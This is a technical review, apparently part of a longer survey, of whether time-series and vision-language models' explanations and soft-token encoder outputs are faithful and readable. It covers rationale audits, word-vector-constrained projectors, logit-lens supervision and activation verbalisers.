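### Checking the rationales against the numbers

Chen, Ni and colleagues also checked written rationales, but only those of TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL. Their judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, split each rationale into claims about the series and labelled each one as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify, without access to the correct answers. A human annotator who could not see the labels agreed with the judge on 95.8% of 240 claims, so the results don't depend much on the choice of judge.

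Only about half of the claims were supported, 49.4% for TimeOmni-1 and 50.1% for TimeOmni-VL. The judge then assessed each rationale as a whole.

| Test of the whole rationale | TimeOmni-1 | TimeOmni-VL |
|---|---|---|
| The data support its factual premises (strict test) | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| Its key steps follow from its premises | 27.3% | 34.3% |
| Its conclusion matches the system's final answer | 64.0% | 92.2% |

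The strict rates are so low partly because each rationale makes several claims. If each claim has an independent 50% chance of being supported, all of them are supported in 12.5% of rationales with three claims and 1.6% of those with six. TimeOmni-VL's higher strict rate may only mean that it makes fewer claims per rationale, since the two systems do equally well on single claims. The strict rate is more relevant to an operator who needs every statement to be right, while the 50% rate is more relevant to one deciding how far to trust a particular sentence.

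The last row of the table is the least informative because a rationale can agree with the final answer and still contain false numbers or bad logic. In one case, TimeOmni-1 correctly calculated the ranges of two series as 14 and about 7.29, but then identified the second as larger and answered accordingly. In another, it placed the highest value of a series at position 72, where the value was 0.23, although the maximum of 3.27 was at position 100. That rationale ended with option A, but the system answered B.

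TimeOmni-1 takes the series as text and TimeOmni-VL takes it as an image. Neither of these audited systems has a separately trained encoder of the kind ChatTS uses, and further training changed both language models. The audit therefore doesn't show whether soft tokens make rationales better or worse. But inaccurate rationales also occur without soft tokens, since TimeOmni-1 got many of its claims wrong even with every number in its prompt.

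### Does the answer follow the evidence that the explanation cites?

The audit compares rationales with the data, so it can find wrong descriptions and invalid inferences but not unfaithful rationales. *TimeLitmus* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests faithfulness more directly. In each question, a model receives a time series and a written description of an event and predicts what will happen next. In the finance questions, it reads a share's recent prices and a news item and predicts a strong or weak rise or fall. In the traffic questions, it reads recent road conditions and an incident report and predicts one of three levels of response.

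The researchers built pairs of questions that differ in only one factor, either in the series or in the event, and that have different correct answers. The model answers and explains each question separately. They then measured how often the explanations mention the changed factor, and what share of those mentions the model's answers support:

support = (pairs where the factor is cited and both answers are correct) / (pairs where the factor is cited).

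In one example, the model MiniMax-M3 saw the same falling share price twice, once with a report that an analyst had downgraded the share and once with a report of an upgrade. Its explanations correctly called the downgrade negative and the upgrade positive. It predicted a strong fall both times, so the upgrade named in the second explanation was not enough to change the answer.

When the researchers changed the series in the traffic questions, eight of the ten models cited the changed factor in more than 90% of pairs. No model had a support rate above 22%. GLM-5 cited the factor in every pair but got both answers right in only 4.4% of pairs.

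The gap is large, but unfaithful explanations don't account for all of it. The support rate requires two correct answers, so it also falls when a model is bad at the task. Random guessing among three levels would get both answers right 11% of the time. On the traffic questions, most models got both answers right about as often as their accuracy on single questions would predict. A model that responds to the changed factor but predicts the wrong level also gets no credit. A fairer test would count how often the answer moves in the expected direction. Another useful control would be to measure how often a model cites a factor that hasn't changed, because a model that always mentions recent traffic will cite it whether or not it has changed.

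The pairs are difficult but solvable. On a sample of the traffic pairs with a changed series, three people got both answers right for 46.7% of pairs on average, compared with 30.0% for the best model on the same questions.

Gong and colleagues used a form of LoRA to fine-tune two smaller models on ordinary questions paired with answers, relevant evidence and short rationales. The models became better at choosing evidence to cite, but their answers did not follow the evidence more consistently.

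All ten models in *TimeLitmus* receive the series as text, so none uses a trained encoder. The paper shows that citing the right evidence is weak proof that a model used it, and there is no obvious reason why an encoder would fix this. But it doesn't measure the gap between citing evidence and using it in systems with soft tokens.

### How to isolate the effect of the encoder

To measure that, researchers would need to train two versions of one system with the same language model, series and target texts. One version would receive the numbers as text and the other as soft tokens. They would then compare the rationales as well as the answers.

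Several studies have come close to testing whether explanations follow the data, but they compare only the answers. Xie and colleagues removed ChatTS's encoder and trained the language model on the same data with the series written as text. The text version did much worse overall and could answer almost no questions about several series at once, though it was better at some tasks, such as describing noise. A larger text model, with 32 billion weights instead of 14 billion, also did worse than ChatTS.

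*Beyond Tokenization* (2026) compares Time-MQA with a version that differs only in having a continuous encoder. The encoder improves most scores, and it is a single linear layer, so the improvement doesn't require a complicated network. *OpenTSLM* compares text with soft tokens in the same small language models, all adapted with LoRA. The best soft-token system had an F1 score of 65.4% on activity recognition, against 60.4% for the best text system. On sleep staging, the scores were 69.9% and 9.1%. The soft-token systems also went through an earlier training stage on simpler series, which may account for part of the difference.

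The advantage does not appear on every task. *MMTS-BENCH* (2026) compares ChatTS-style systems, trained on a smaller language model with three kinds of encoder, with the same model reading plain text. The encoders made little difference on two groups of tasks, improved results on a third, and worsened them on a fourth.

These comparisons suggest that soft tokens usually make answers more accurate, especially when there are many readings or several series. The same may not be true of explanations. A model that reads numbers as text can copy −15.5 into its rationale, whereas one that reads soft tokens has to recover the value from a vector. With an encoder, explanations might therefore describe the overall shape of the data more accurately but exact values less accurately. No published study appears to have tested this.

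If the language model in this comparison is fully frozen, the text version has nothing to train, while the soft-token version has its encoder and projector. To compensate, researchers could either adapt both language models with the same amount of LoRA, or give the text version a trained prompt that contains no information about the series, as Petkar and colleagues did for graphs. The series would also have to be short. Ten seconds of a 12-lead ECG take up about 80,000 tokens as text, so many that *OpenTSLM* could not train a text version.

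The two versions should receive the same statistics in words, because otherwise the soft-token version might take its answer from the stated mean and variance. The encoder's design also matters because the sensor tokens can depend on the question, as they do in ITFormer, which *Lapras* describes. Asking such a system "why?" instead of "which activity?" gives the language model different vectors, so its explanation might rest on information that didn't contribute to its answer. Encoders that process the series without the question, like those in *OpenTSLM*, avoid this problem.

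ChatTS's data generator would suit this test well because it sets every attribute of a series and can change one at a time. Researchers could remove a spike that a rationale cites, leave everything else the same, and check whether the answer and the rationale change.

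## Can an encoder be built so that its output stays readable?

Engineers can try to keep a projector's output readable by restricting it during training. Some designs build every soft token from the language model's word vectors. Others let the soft tokens take any form but add a training reward for matching the right words. Most studies of these designs report accuracy, and few check whether a person can read the result. Krojer and colleagues could read 68% of image vectors on average from projectors without such restrictions, which is already a fairly high baseline.

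### Averages of word vectors

Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *AlignVLM*, describe a projector for document images that can only output weighted averages of word vectors. For an encoder vector v, it computes

p = softmax(LayerNorm(W₂ LayerNorm(W₁ v))),

soft token = Σᵢ pᵢ eᵢ,

where eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token in the vocabulary, W₁ and W₂ are trained, and LayerNorm is a rescaling step. The softmax makes every weight positive and makes them add up to 1, so the soft token always lies in the region that the word vectors enclose. W₂ starts as a copy of the language head, so training begins with the model's own associations between vectors and words.

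With a 3-billion-weight Llama model and the same training data, an ordinary projector averaged 53.1 on nine document benchmarks, and AlignVLM averaged 58.8. A third projector, Ovis, also outputs weighted averages, but of new vectors that it learns for images. It averaged 54.7, which suggests that most of AlignVLM's gain comes from using word vectors and not from averaging alone. (Ovis also has many more weights to learn, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

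Masry and colleagues trained the language model too, so we don't know whether the gain would hold with a frozen one. Documents are also an easy case for this design because, unlike sensor readings, they are full of printed words, which the vocabulary can represent directly.

The restriction makes the system much less sensitive to noise. When the researchers added random noise to the encoder's output, the average score fell by 25.5 points with the ordinary projector and by 1.7 with AlignVLM. But this lower sensitivity may also cause the projector to miss small details. In one test, AlignVLM read the name "Gorden" as "Garden", and Masry and colleagues suspect that it favours common words.

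*LangBridge* (Liao, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar sum over 19,200 common tokens that the Llama and Qwen models share. Its accuracy is close to that of an ordinary projector. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, LangBridge scored 62.9 on a test of questions about images and the ordinary projector scored 62.7, while both scored 57.8 on questions about text in images. Here too, the second training stage changes the whole language model.

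They call the weights a probability distribution, but the formula they print has no softmax:

p = W · MLP(v),

where MLP is a small network. If the system works as printed, the weights can be negative or larger than 1, and the restriction has almost no force. The 19,200 word vectors almost certainly span the whole 4,096-dimensional space of LLaMA3-8B, so some set of weights would produce any soft token at all. A weight of −1 on "falling" would also be hard to interpret.

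Liao and colleagues looked up the words nearest to image vectors, but only for ordinary projectors. During training, the nearest words for a picture of apples changed from "Arts" to "Green Apple". This change was their reason for building LangBridge, but it isn't evidence that LangBridge's own weights are readable.

### When can a person read the weights?

If the ankle system had a projector like AlignVLM's, all three of these soft tokens would satisfy its formula, at least very nearly. The effective number of words is 1 / Σ pᵢ², which equals 1 when a single word has all the weight and n when n words share it equally.

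| Weights | Effective number of words | What a person could read |
|---|---|---|
| 60% "rising", 30% "spike", 10% "noisy" | 2.2 | A noisy rise with a spike |
| 0.02% on each of 5,000 words | 5,000 | Nothing |
| 100% "purple", whenever the wearer is jogging | 1 | "Purple", which doesn't describe the data |

The even mixture is unreadable, although it consists entirely of words. It can still carry information, because a small change in the mixture slightly changes the vector, and later layers can respond to the difference.

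AlignVLM's weights seem closer to the second row than the first. When Masry and colleagues averaged them over all patches of 100 document images, the top token had a weight of only 0.0118. They conclude that a patch contains too much information to map to a few words. The average doesn't establish this, since it would look the same if each patch used a single word that varied from patch to patch.

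But document pages are largely white, and the tokens with the highest weights were mostly punctuation marks used for white areas. If half the patches were white, a mark with an average weight of 1.18% across all patches could average at most about 2.4% on the white ones. Unless the white patches use many different marks, each patch's weight must be spread over many tokens.

The formula itself may contribute to this. The outer LayerNorm rescales the model's roughly 128,000 scores to a variance of 1. If the scores then followed a bell curve, the top word would get less than 0.1% of the weight. To concentrate the weight on one word, training has to enlarge the scores or push one far above the rest. A penalty on the effective number of words would encourage this concentration, but it would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

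Even concentrated weights can mislead, because the language model receives only the weighted sum of the token vectors. Suppose the vector for "rising" is (2, 0), for "falling" (0, 2) and for "steady" (1, 1). A soft token that is half "rising" and half "falling" is (1, 1), the same as the vector for "steady", but a person reading the weights would expect a series that goes up and down. With 128,256 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the softmax weights can change in at least 124,159 independent directions without changing the soft token. Anyone reading the weights should therefore also check which words' vectors the sum resembles.

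AlignVLM averages vectors from the input table, but soft tokens from ordinary projectors mostly resemble words in context. It may be better for a projector to average the stored vectors that LatentLens uses, each of which comes with a sentence.

### One word per vector

Averaging is unnecessary if the encoder has to output actual vocabulary tokens. Two systems from 2023, LQAE and SPAE, took this approach with images and frozen language models. In general, an encoder of this type replaces its output z with the nearest entry in a table:

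k = argminᵢ ‖z − eᵢ‖, soft token = eₖ.

If the table contains the model's word embeddings, the image becomes a string of tokens that anyone can print.

According to Zheng and colleagues, LQAE learned to do this without any paired images and text, and a language model could then classify images from a few examples in its prompt. Such training doesn't require the token for a picture of a horse to have anything to do with horses. SPAE added guidance from CLIP, an image encoder trained on captions, which made the tokens related to the image's content. Restricting the output to words therefore made it printable, but relating those words to the image took additional training.

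This approach also limits how much each position can convey. One choice among 128,256 tokens carries at most 17 bits, so the ankle window's 33 positions could carry at most 561 bits. That is plenty to name an activity but could be too little to reproduce 32 precise readings. Zheng and colleagues report that LQAE fails at basic image repair such as deblurring, which requires fine detail.

### Text prototypes for time series

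Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Time-LLM*, brought word vectors into forecasting with a fully frozen Llama-7B. Their system cuts a series into short patches and turns each into a vector. It also condenses the vocabulary into a small set of text prototypes, E′ = AE, where E is the table of word embeddings and A is trained. An attention step then combines the prototypes for each patch:

Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

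where Q comes from the patches, and K = E′W_K and V = E′W_V come from the prototypes. A last linear layer turns Z into soft tokens, and a task head outputs the forecast.

In Jin and colleagues' illustration, prototypes such as "short up" and "steady down" combine to describe a patch, and the result stays in the space in which the language model was pretrained. The formula doesn't guarantee that prototypes have such meanings or that the result stays in that space. The entries of A can be negative, so a prototype need not be an average of words, and W_V and the last layer can move the result anywhere their dimensions allow. The system also trains only on forecasting error, so training doesn't favor a vector that means "short up" over any other useful vector.

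Jin and colleagues report that removing the prototype step raised errors by 9.2% on average. In their case study, ten randomly chosen prototypes were most relevant to words that describe time series.

An independent study, *Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models* (Sun, Qian and Tsang, 2025), found that the prototypes in Time-LLM did not consistently improve forecasts and were not readable. The study measured forecasting error on readings from electricity transformers with and without the prototypes. On one dataset, removing them lowered the error from 0.448 to 0.433 with GPT-2 as the language model, but raised it from 0.434 to 0.436 with Llama 2.

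They then compared the prototypes with 80 words about time series, such as "seasonality", and 80 unrelated words, such as "book". The prototypes were no closer to the time-series words than to the unrelated ones, and many prototypes resembled one another. The nearest words to the finished soft tokens included "Mania", "beetle" and "Module". This comparison used the input embeddings, so a better lens might reveal more about the soft tokens. The test is fairer for the prototypes because the system builds them directly from those embeddings.

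Using time-series words as the prototypes would at least make them readable. Sun and colleagues tried this, and it did not improve the forecasts.

### Rewarding the right words

A different approach leaves the projector's formula alone and adds a term to the loss. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, use photographs in which people have drawn boxes around objects. If the box contains a cat, the extra loss is

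L_lens = mean over patches inside the box of −log p("cat") + mean over patches outside of −log(1 − p("cat")),

where p("cat") is the probability that the logit lens gives the word at that patch. Training minimises the usual text loss plus 0.5 × L_lens. If p("cat") is 0.1 on every patch, the first term is 2.3 and the second only 0.1, so most of the pressure is to raise the probability inside the box.

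They applied this to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained the language model along with the projector. The ratio of an object's probability inside its box to its probability across the whole image was about three times as high as after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on general questions about images stayed about the same or rose slightly, for example from 80.6% to 80.9% for Qwen on one benchmark.

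One would expect sharper maps after training on the same lens that produces them, so tasks that don't use the lens give better evidence. Qwen's accuracy at judging whether an object is present in an image rose from 90.5% to 93.9%. Its median error when pointing to kinds of object that weren't in the extra training fell from 6.95 to 6.30 pixels.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki apply the loss only to hidden states after the last layer, which makes it doubtful that the maps are more faithful explanations, as they claim. No attention step follows that layer, so only the lens uses the final hidden states at the image positions. A map made there could therefore be perfect without influencing the answer. The gains on other tasks suggest that the training also changed earlier layers, but the maps don't show what those layers contribute.

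With a frozen language model, the same loss could train only the projector. Labels for the ankle system would take little work to produce, because the program that writes the descriptions already finds where each fall starts and ends. If applied at several middle layers, the loss would also act where the vectors can still affect the answer.

### Sensor encoders trained with captions

A sensor encoder can also be linked to language earlier, during its own training. *SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush et al., 2025) trained encoders on 59.7 million hours of smartwatch and fitness tracker data from more than 103,000 people. A program wrote captions for the data at three levels: statistics such as the average heart rate, patterns such as a rising trend, and events such as a bike ride.

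One part of the loss brings each day's sensor vector s closer to the vector v of its own caption than to those of other captions:

−log [ exp(sim(sᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(sim(sᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) ],

where sim is similarity and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences count. A matching term compares each caption with all the days, and another part of the loss trains the system to write the caption. SensorLM has its own text decoder, so it isn't a frozen hybrid, but engineers could attach such an encoder to a frozen model.

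In *Learning Transferable Sensor Models via Language-Informed Pretraining*, Chen, Pillai and colleagues (2026) trained a similar encoder, SLIP, on about 600,000 pairs of series and captions. They built its text components from Gemma3-270M, a small pretrained language model. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its output. The classifier averaged 76.6% over 11 datasets, compared with 73.0% for the best rival.

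They also tested how well the vectors match language directly, by choosing the label whose text vector was most similar to the sensor vector. This method averaged 38.4%. On WISDM, an activity dataset, the linear classifier reached 82.3% but text matching reached only 7.5%. The encoder's vectors contained information about the activity, but mostly not in a form that matched the text vector of its name. Training with captions made the vectors more useful, but did not make them readable by this measure.

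The content of the captions matters. When Chen, Pillai and colleagues paired each series with the wrong caption as a control for SLIP, the classifier's average fell from 77.1% to 62.2%. SensorLLM's study lacked this control. The SLIP result makes it less likely that SensorLLM gained only from longer training, though some of the drop may be due to harm from the wrong captions.

Freezing the text encoder lowered the classifier's average to 73.6% and accuracy on questions about sensor data from 64.8% to 57.1%. Chen, Pillai and colleagues think the sensor encoder then has to match fixed text vectors that may not suit the signals. Attaching a sensor encoder to a fully frozen language model could similarly reduce performance.

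### Words used as codes

The "purple" row of the earlier table is the hardest case, because the soft token is a single familiar word. If a task head takes the result as input, training can assign any word to any class. "Purple" can mean jogging and "chair" can mean cycling, and accuracy will be as high as with sensible words.

It is harder for an encoder to use "purple" to mean jogging when a frozen language model has to write descriptions from its output, because the frozen model has learned no connection between the two. This protection weakens when training can also change the language model, as in AlignVLM and LangBridge. AlignVLM's use of punctuation for white space is a mild example of a token standing for something else. A person can guess why a comma might stand for a gap, but wouldn't know from the comma alone that it does.

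An encoder can also carry hidden information in the exact weights it gives to words. A person would read 60% "rising" and 30% "spike" the same way as 58% and 32%, but a task head could use the difference to separate two activities. To check for this, researchers could round the weights, keep only the top few words and measure accuracy again. If it falls sharply, the words shown to the user leave out information the system relies on.

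Three other tests look for arbitrary words. The examples again use the ankle system.

| Test | Result if the meaning matters | Result if the word is a code |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with a synonym, such as "falling" with "dropping" | The answer rarely changes | The answer often changes |
| Show people only the words and ask which activity the system will choose | They do much better than the 8.3% expected from guessing among twelve | They do little better than guessing |
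| Retrain with another random seed | The same data get words with similar meanings | The same data get unrelated words |

Replacing a word in the encoder's output with a synonym can be a misleading test of whether the output is readable. Synonyms tend to have similar vectors, so if the encoder uses "purple" as a code for something else, the system might still work when "purple" is changed to "violet". Researchers should also try unrelated words whose vectors are equally close to the original. If these work as well as synonyms, the system is responding to the vector's position rather than the word's meaning.

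People in the prediction test should not see examples with answers beforehand, because they could memorise that "purple" means jogging. They should predict the system's answer, even when it is wrong, because predicting the true activity would test only whether the words describe the data.

Requiring exact word matches is too strict for the retraining test, since a new seed also changes many of the words for an ordinary image projector. Words that stay the same across runs could still be a code, because AlignVLM's W₂ is initialized from the language head every time, which could lead to the same arbitrary word in every run.

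LangBridge allows a further test because its weights refer to tokens that several language models share. Researchers could apply the same weights to the word vectors of a second, frozen model. A code that depended on changes to the first model would probably fail in the second. Liao and colleagues moved projectors between models with little loss of accuracy, but they then trained the second model, so it could have learned the code.

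The closest published test is again of Time-LLM, where Sun and colleagues replaced the word embeddings that its prototypes are built from with random values. Replacing all of them raised the error on one dataset from 0.448 to 0.450 with GPT-2, and from 0.431 to 0.463, or about 7%, with Llama 2. Replacing more words didn't always increase the error. On a second dataset, Llama 2's error was 0.439 with 40% of the words replaced and 0.393 with all of them replaced. The forecasts seem to depend little on what the words mean, at least with GPT-2.

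They also checked whether a word such as "beetle" consistently stands for one kind of pattern, which would make it a code that people could learn. They grouped patches by their nearest words and calculated

index = 1 − exp(−0.05 × D_between / D_within),

where D_between measures how much the groups differ in features such as the number of turning points, and D_within measures the variation inside each group. With the language model BERT, the index reached its maximum of 1 when they used the four nearest words, while GPT-2 needed eleven.

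However, the index is always 1 when every patch has a different list of words, which is more likely with longer lists. Giving each patch a serial number would also produce a score of 1. A better test would take the word lists from one part of the data and check whether they pick out the same patterns in another part.

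## Can another model translate the vectors into sentences?

Engineers can also have a language model, called a verbaliser, describe the encoder's vectors in sentences without changing the encoder. Unlike a lens, which needs no training and can only return words or sentences from its collection, a verbaliser usually needs training and writes new text. This lets it describe things that no stored sentence covers, but it can also describe things that aren't in the vector.

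### How a verbaliser works

To translate the soft token at the dip in the ankle readings, a researcher writes a question such as "What does X mean?", replaces X with the soft token, and has the verbaliser write an answer. If the vector comes from a different network, a trained adapter first maps it into the verbaliser's embedding space. Some methods insert the vector into an early layer rather than at the input.

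To train a verbaliser, researchers need vectors whose meaning they already know. In the ankle system, the program that finds rises and falls could supply the descriptions. A hybrid system that learns to write captions uses the same training loss, so it is in effect already a verbaliser for its own encoder. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a verbaliser with the same layout as many hybrids, in which an adapter turns one hidden state into several soft tokens for a language model adapted with LoRA. But a verbaliser is meant to reveal what the network under study learned from some other task, and it leaves that network unchanged.

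### Vectors from recommenders and image classifiers

Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models*, built ELM, a model that turns vectors representing films and users in a recommender system into text. The film vectors came from plot descriptions and reviews. For each of 24 tasks, such as summarising or reviewing a film, a larger model wrote a target text from the film's title, and ELM learned to write the same text from the film's vector. The researchers first trained a two-layer adapter with the language model PaLM 2-XS frozen, then fine-tuned the whole model.

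ELM's descriptions were tested against their vectors by passing the text through the encoder that had produced the film vectors and computing the cosine similarity between the new vector and the original. The averages for the 24 tasks ranged from 0.77 to 0.96. The text was also used to rank films, and these rankings had rank correlations of between 0.46 and 0.96 with people's actual ratings.

The cosine test is easier to pass than it looks. Positive reviews scored 0.94 and negative reviews 0.93, so the score hardly depends on whether the text praises or criticises the film. The cosine also didn't match the judgements of the 100 people who rated the output for each task. Texts about the similarities between two films had a cosine of 0.86, but the raters gave them only 0.37 out of 1 for consistency with the plots. Texts about what a film shares with its nearest neighbour had the lowest cosine,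 0.77, but a plot rating of 0.91.

Film vectors made from text are also an easy case. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained a second model on user vectors made only from ratings. These vectors are more like sensor vectors because they were made without text. A larger model wrote each target profile from five films the user liked and five they disliked. The profiles could be tested by how well they predicted the user's other preferences, which is a more useful check than similarity to a reference text.

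In *TExplain*, Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to connect a frozen image classifier to a frozen language model, using about 14 million captioned images. For each image, the system samples 1,000 sentences and keeps the most frequent words, which should remove details that the language model invents only occasionally. For photographs of fish, "water" was more prominent than "fish", and Taghanaki and colleagues concluded that the classifier probably relies on the background.

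Tests that hid the main object supported this kind of conclusion. For some bird photographs, the classifier still named a kind of bird when only the branches were visible. These tests don't depend on the language model, so they are good evidence about those photographs. The frequent words alone are weaker evidence. Captions of fish often mention water, so the language model could add "water" to most of the 1,000 sentences even if the vectors contained no information about it. The system also reads all 577 vectors from the classifier's last stage, while a standard classifier of this type computes its label from only one of them. "Water" could therefore describe something that the classifier detected but didn't use to choose its label.

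### Hidden states of language models

Most later work describes the hidden states of language models that process ordinary text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compares two early methods. Patchscopes (2024), which needs no training, copies a hidden state into the same model while that model processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". LatentQA (2024) fine-tunes a verbaliser to answer questions about the hidden states of a whole text.

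Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can. They kept the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, fixed and fine-tuned both copies of it and other models as explainers. They began with directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many parts, each tending to be active on one kind of text. A direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might be labelled "city names". The explainer receives the direction as a soft token and has to write the label.

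| Method | Match with the known label, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain itself | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain Llama | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, adapter with random starting weights | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, adapter first trained to align the two models | 74.1 |
| Label of the most similar training direction | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 |

Looking up the most similar labelled direction works much like a lens, so training improved on a lens by about 18 points here. The alignment of the vector spaces mattered more than the explainer's size, and the gap grew with complete hidden states instead of single directions. For hidden states, the score was 100 times the correlation between where the explanation predicts activity and where it occurs. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7, while the 70-billion-weight model scored 12.6 without prior alignment and 33.8 with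 it. A verbaliser for a sensor encoder always starts with an unfamiliar vector space, so its adapter is likely to need careful training.

Li, Guo and colleagues also trained explainers on the results of interventions. In one task, they gave the target model the words "Paris is the capital of", replaced a hidden state with the one from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted its own result exactly in 64.0% of cases, up from 5.0%. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same examples, predicted Qwen's result in 54.1%. In another task, the explainer had to predict what would happen if a hint were removed from a multiple-choice question. Qwen predicted its own behavior correctly in 83.4% of cases, compared with 58.1% for Llama. Because these targets record what influenced the output, the training rewards faithful explanations, at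 least for these narrow types of question.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also describe directions from sparse autoencoders, but they add the direction to hidden states inside the model:

h′ = h + α n v̂,

where h is the hidden state at a position in the prompt, v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the hidden states there and α is 0.2. They insert it after layer 16 of Gemma-3-27B, freeze the layers up to that point and train the later ones. With 48,000 training examples, the descriptions agreed with the reference labels for 52.3% of 1,000 unseen directions, up from 1.6% without training. When they inserted "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" together, the verbaliser wrote "love of coffee".

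A linear adapter, Wx + b, lets the large verbaliser describe vectors from a smaller model. The adapter is trained to predict the larger model's hidden states from the smaller model's on the same text. It maps a direction v to Wv, because b cancels when the output without v is subtracted from the output with v. On directions from a model with 1 billion weights, the adapter and large verbaliser reached 18.2% agreement, about the same as the 17.6% for a verbaliser trained specifically for that model. For a model with 4 billion weights, they reached 32.8%, compared with 37.6% for the specifically trained verbaliser.

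The adapter saves researchers from labelling directions for each new model, but this approach wouldn't transfer easily to sensors. A sensor encoder can't process text, so researchers would have to pair its vector for a series with the verbaliser's hidden states for a description of that series. The adapter would then learn to treat the vector as if it contained everything in the description. The reference labels are also uncertain, because other language models inferred them from examples. Meng and colleagues note that agreement doesn't establish that a description is correct.

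### Time-series reasoning decoded afterwards

The time-series method *Lapras* replaces written reasoning with six vectors. After processing the series and the question, the model passes its last hidden state through a small trained network and feeds the result back as the next input. It does this six times before writing the answer. During training, a copy of the model also learns to write out its reasoning, and a loss pulls the two versions' hidden states together at the first token of the answer. Training changes all of the language model's weights.

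With ChatTS as the starting model, the average F1 score on five tasks was 57.7% with written reasoning, 63.5% with direct answers and 68.5% with the six vectors. The paper attributes the poor result for written reasoning to early mistakes in describing the series, which lead to errors in later steps. In a related experiment, another model's answers on one benchmark were 22 percentage points less accurate when based on its own description than when based on a reference description. But the language model that wrote the references had been given the correct answer, so hints in the references may explain some of the gap.

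*Lapras* then uses the language head to turn the six vectors into text, which looks like step-by-step reasoning. The paper checks this text only in case studies, by comparing it with the reference rationale for the same question. It doesn't count how many of the decoded claims are true of the series, as audits of written rationales do, or change the vectors to see whether the answer changes too. Text that resembles the reference is plausible, but it may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. The training loss compares hidden states only at the answer, so nothing directly ties a particular vector to a particular step.

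The language head turns one vector into only one token, so the model presumably has to keep writing to produce a full sentence, while the series is still in its context. Some of that sentence could then come from the series rather than the vector.

A better test would need little new data. One of the five benchmarks pairs each series with an altered version that has the same question but a different correct answer. *Lapras* scores only the answers, but researchers could also decode the vectors for both series and check whether the text changes accordingly.

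### Does the description come from the vector?

The main objection to verbalisers is that they can base a good description on common patterns in their training data instead of the vector. If the prompt labels a vector as ankle-sensor data, a verbaliser can mention a foot striking the ground and will often be right. A reader who compared the text with the activity would then find nothing wrong, even if the vector contained only noise.

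Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this with factual questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B as both target and verbaliser, the LatentQA method was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. The same model was also right 64% of the time when it received the original text instead of hidden states. Good results on these questions therefore don't show that a verbaliser reveals anything about the target beyond the text it was given.

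The researchers then fine-tuned the target model on biographies of invented people, which the verbaliser had not seen. When a person's name suggested a nationality and the biography agreed, the LatentQA method gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. With made-up names and made-up facts it was zero, although the target had learned those facts, so the verbaliser had apparently been guessing from the names.

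In the reverse setup, where only the verbaliser knew the invented facts, it still stated them in 12–45% of cases. A faithful description of the target would not have contained them. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would explain the lower end of that range but not the upper.

The verbaliser may not have caused all of these failures, because the facts may have been hard to recover from the target's hidden states with any method. In a related experiment, a simple classifier trained directly on those hidden states found the right fact in only 18–38% of cases, depending on the question.

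Li, Guo and colleagues found that models have an advantage in explaining themselves, which is some evidence that explainers use more than the input text and general knowledge. But a copy of the target also shares its knowledge and tendencies, so it could predict the target's behaviour without reading the inserted vector. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to improve general-purpose verbalisers by training them on better conversations and giving them hidden states from more layers. They report only marginal gains in capability, though the verbalisers became much more practical to use.

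A user could also try to measure the verbaliser's confidence in its answers. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used a harder test, in which the verbaliser must recover a secret word that a model has learned but never writes. For free-text answers, agreement among twenty sampled answers was the best indicator of correctness. Asking the verbaliser to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. However, agreement would not expose a fixed habit, such as mentioning a foot strike for every ankle sensor, because the habit would appear in all twenty answers.

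A verbaliser that only repeats its input is more useful for soft tokens from sensors than for text, which a person can already read. If the verbaliser can describe a series from its soft tokens alone, the encoder must have kept that information. For this test, the prompt must leave out the sensor's position and the activity label. Researchers should also give the verbaliser vectors from other windows, to measure how often its usual phrases fit by chance.

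### Turning the description back into a vector

In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces*, the round trip from vector to text and back served only as a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use it for training. One copy of a language model describes a hidden state h in words, and another copy reconstructs the vector, ĥ, from the words alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, so nobody has to know in advance what the vectors mean. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

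FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is the average over many vectors and h̄ is the average vector. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a system that always returned the average vector would score 0. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the score was about 0.6 to 0.8.

Suppose an encoder turns vibration readings from a pump into vectors, and 90% of their variance reflects the pump's load and 10% reflects the vibration frequency. A description that gives the load perfectly but omits the frequency can reach an FVE of 0.9, though an engineer looking for a fault might need that frequency. If the description also includes a claim that a worn bearing is at fault, the score won't fall as long as the claim doesn't change the model's reconstruction.

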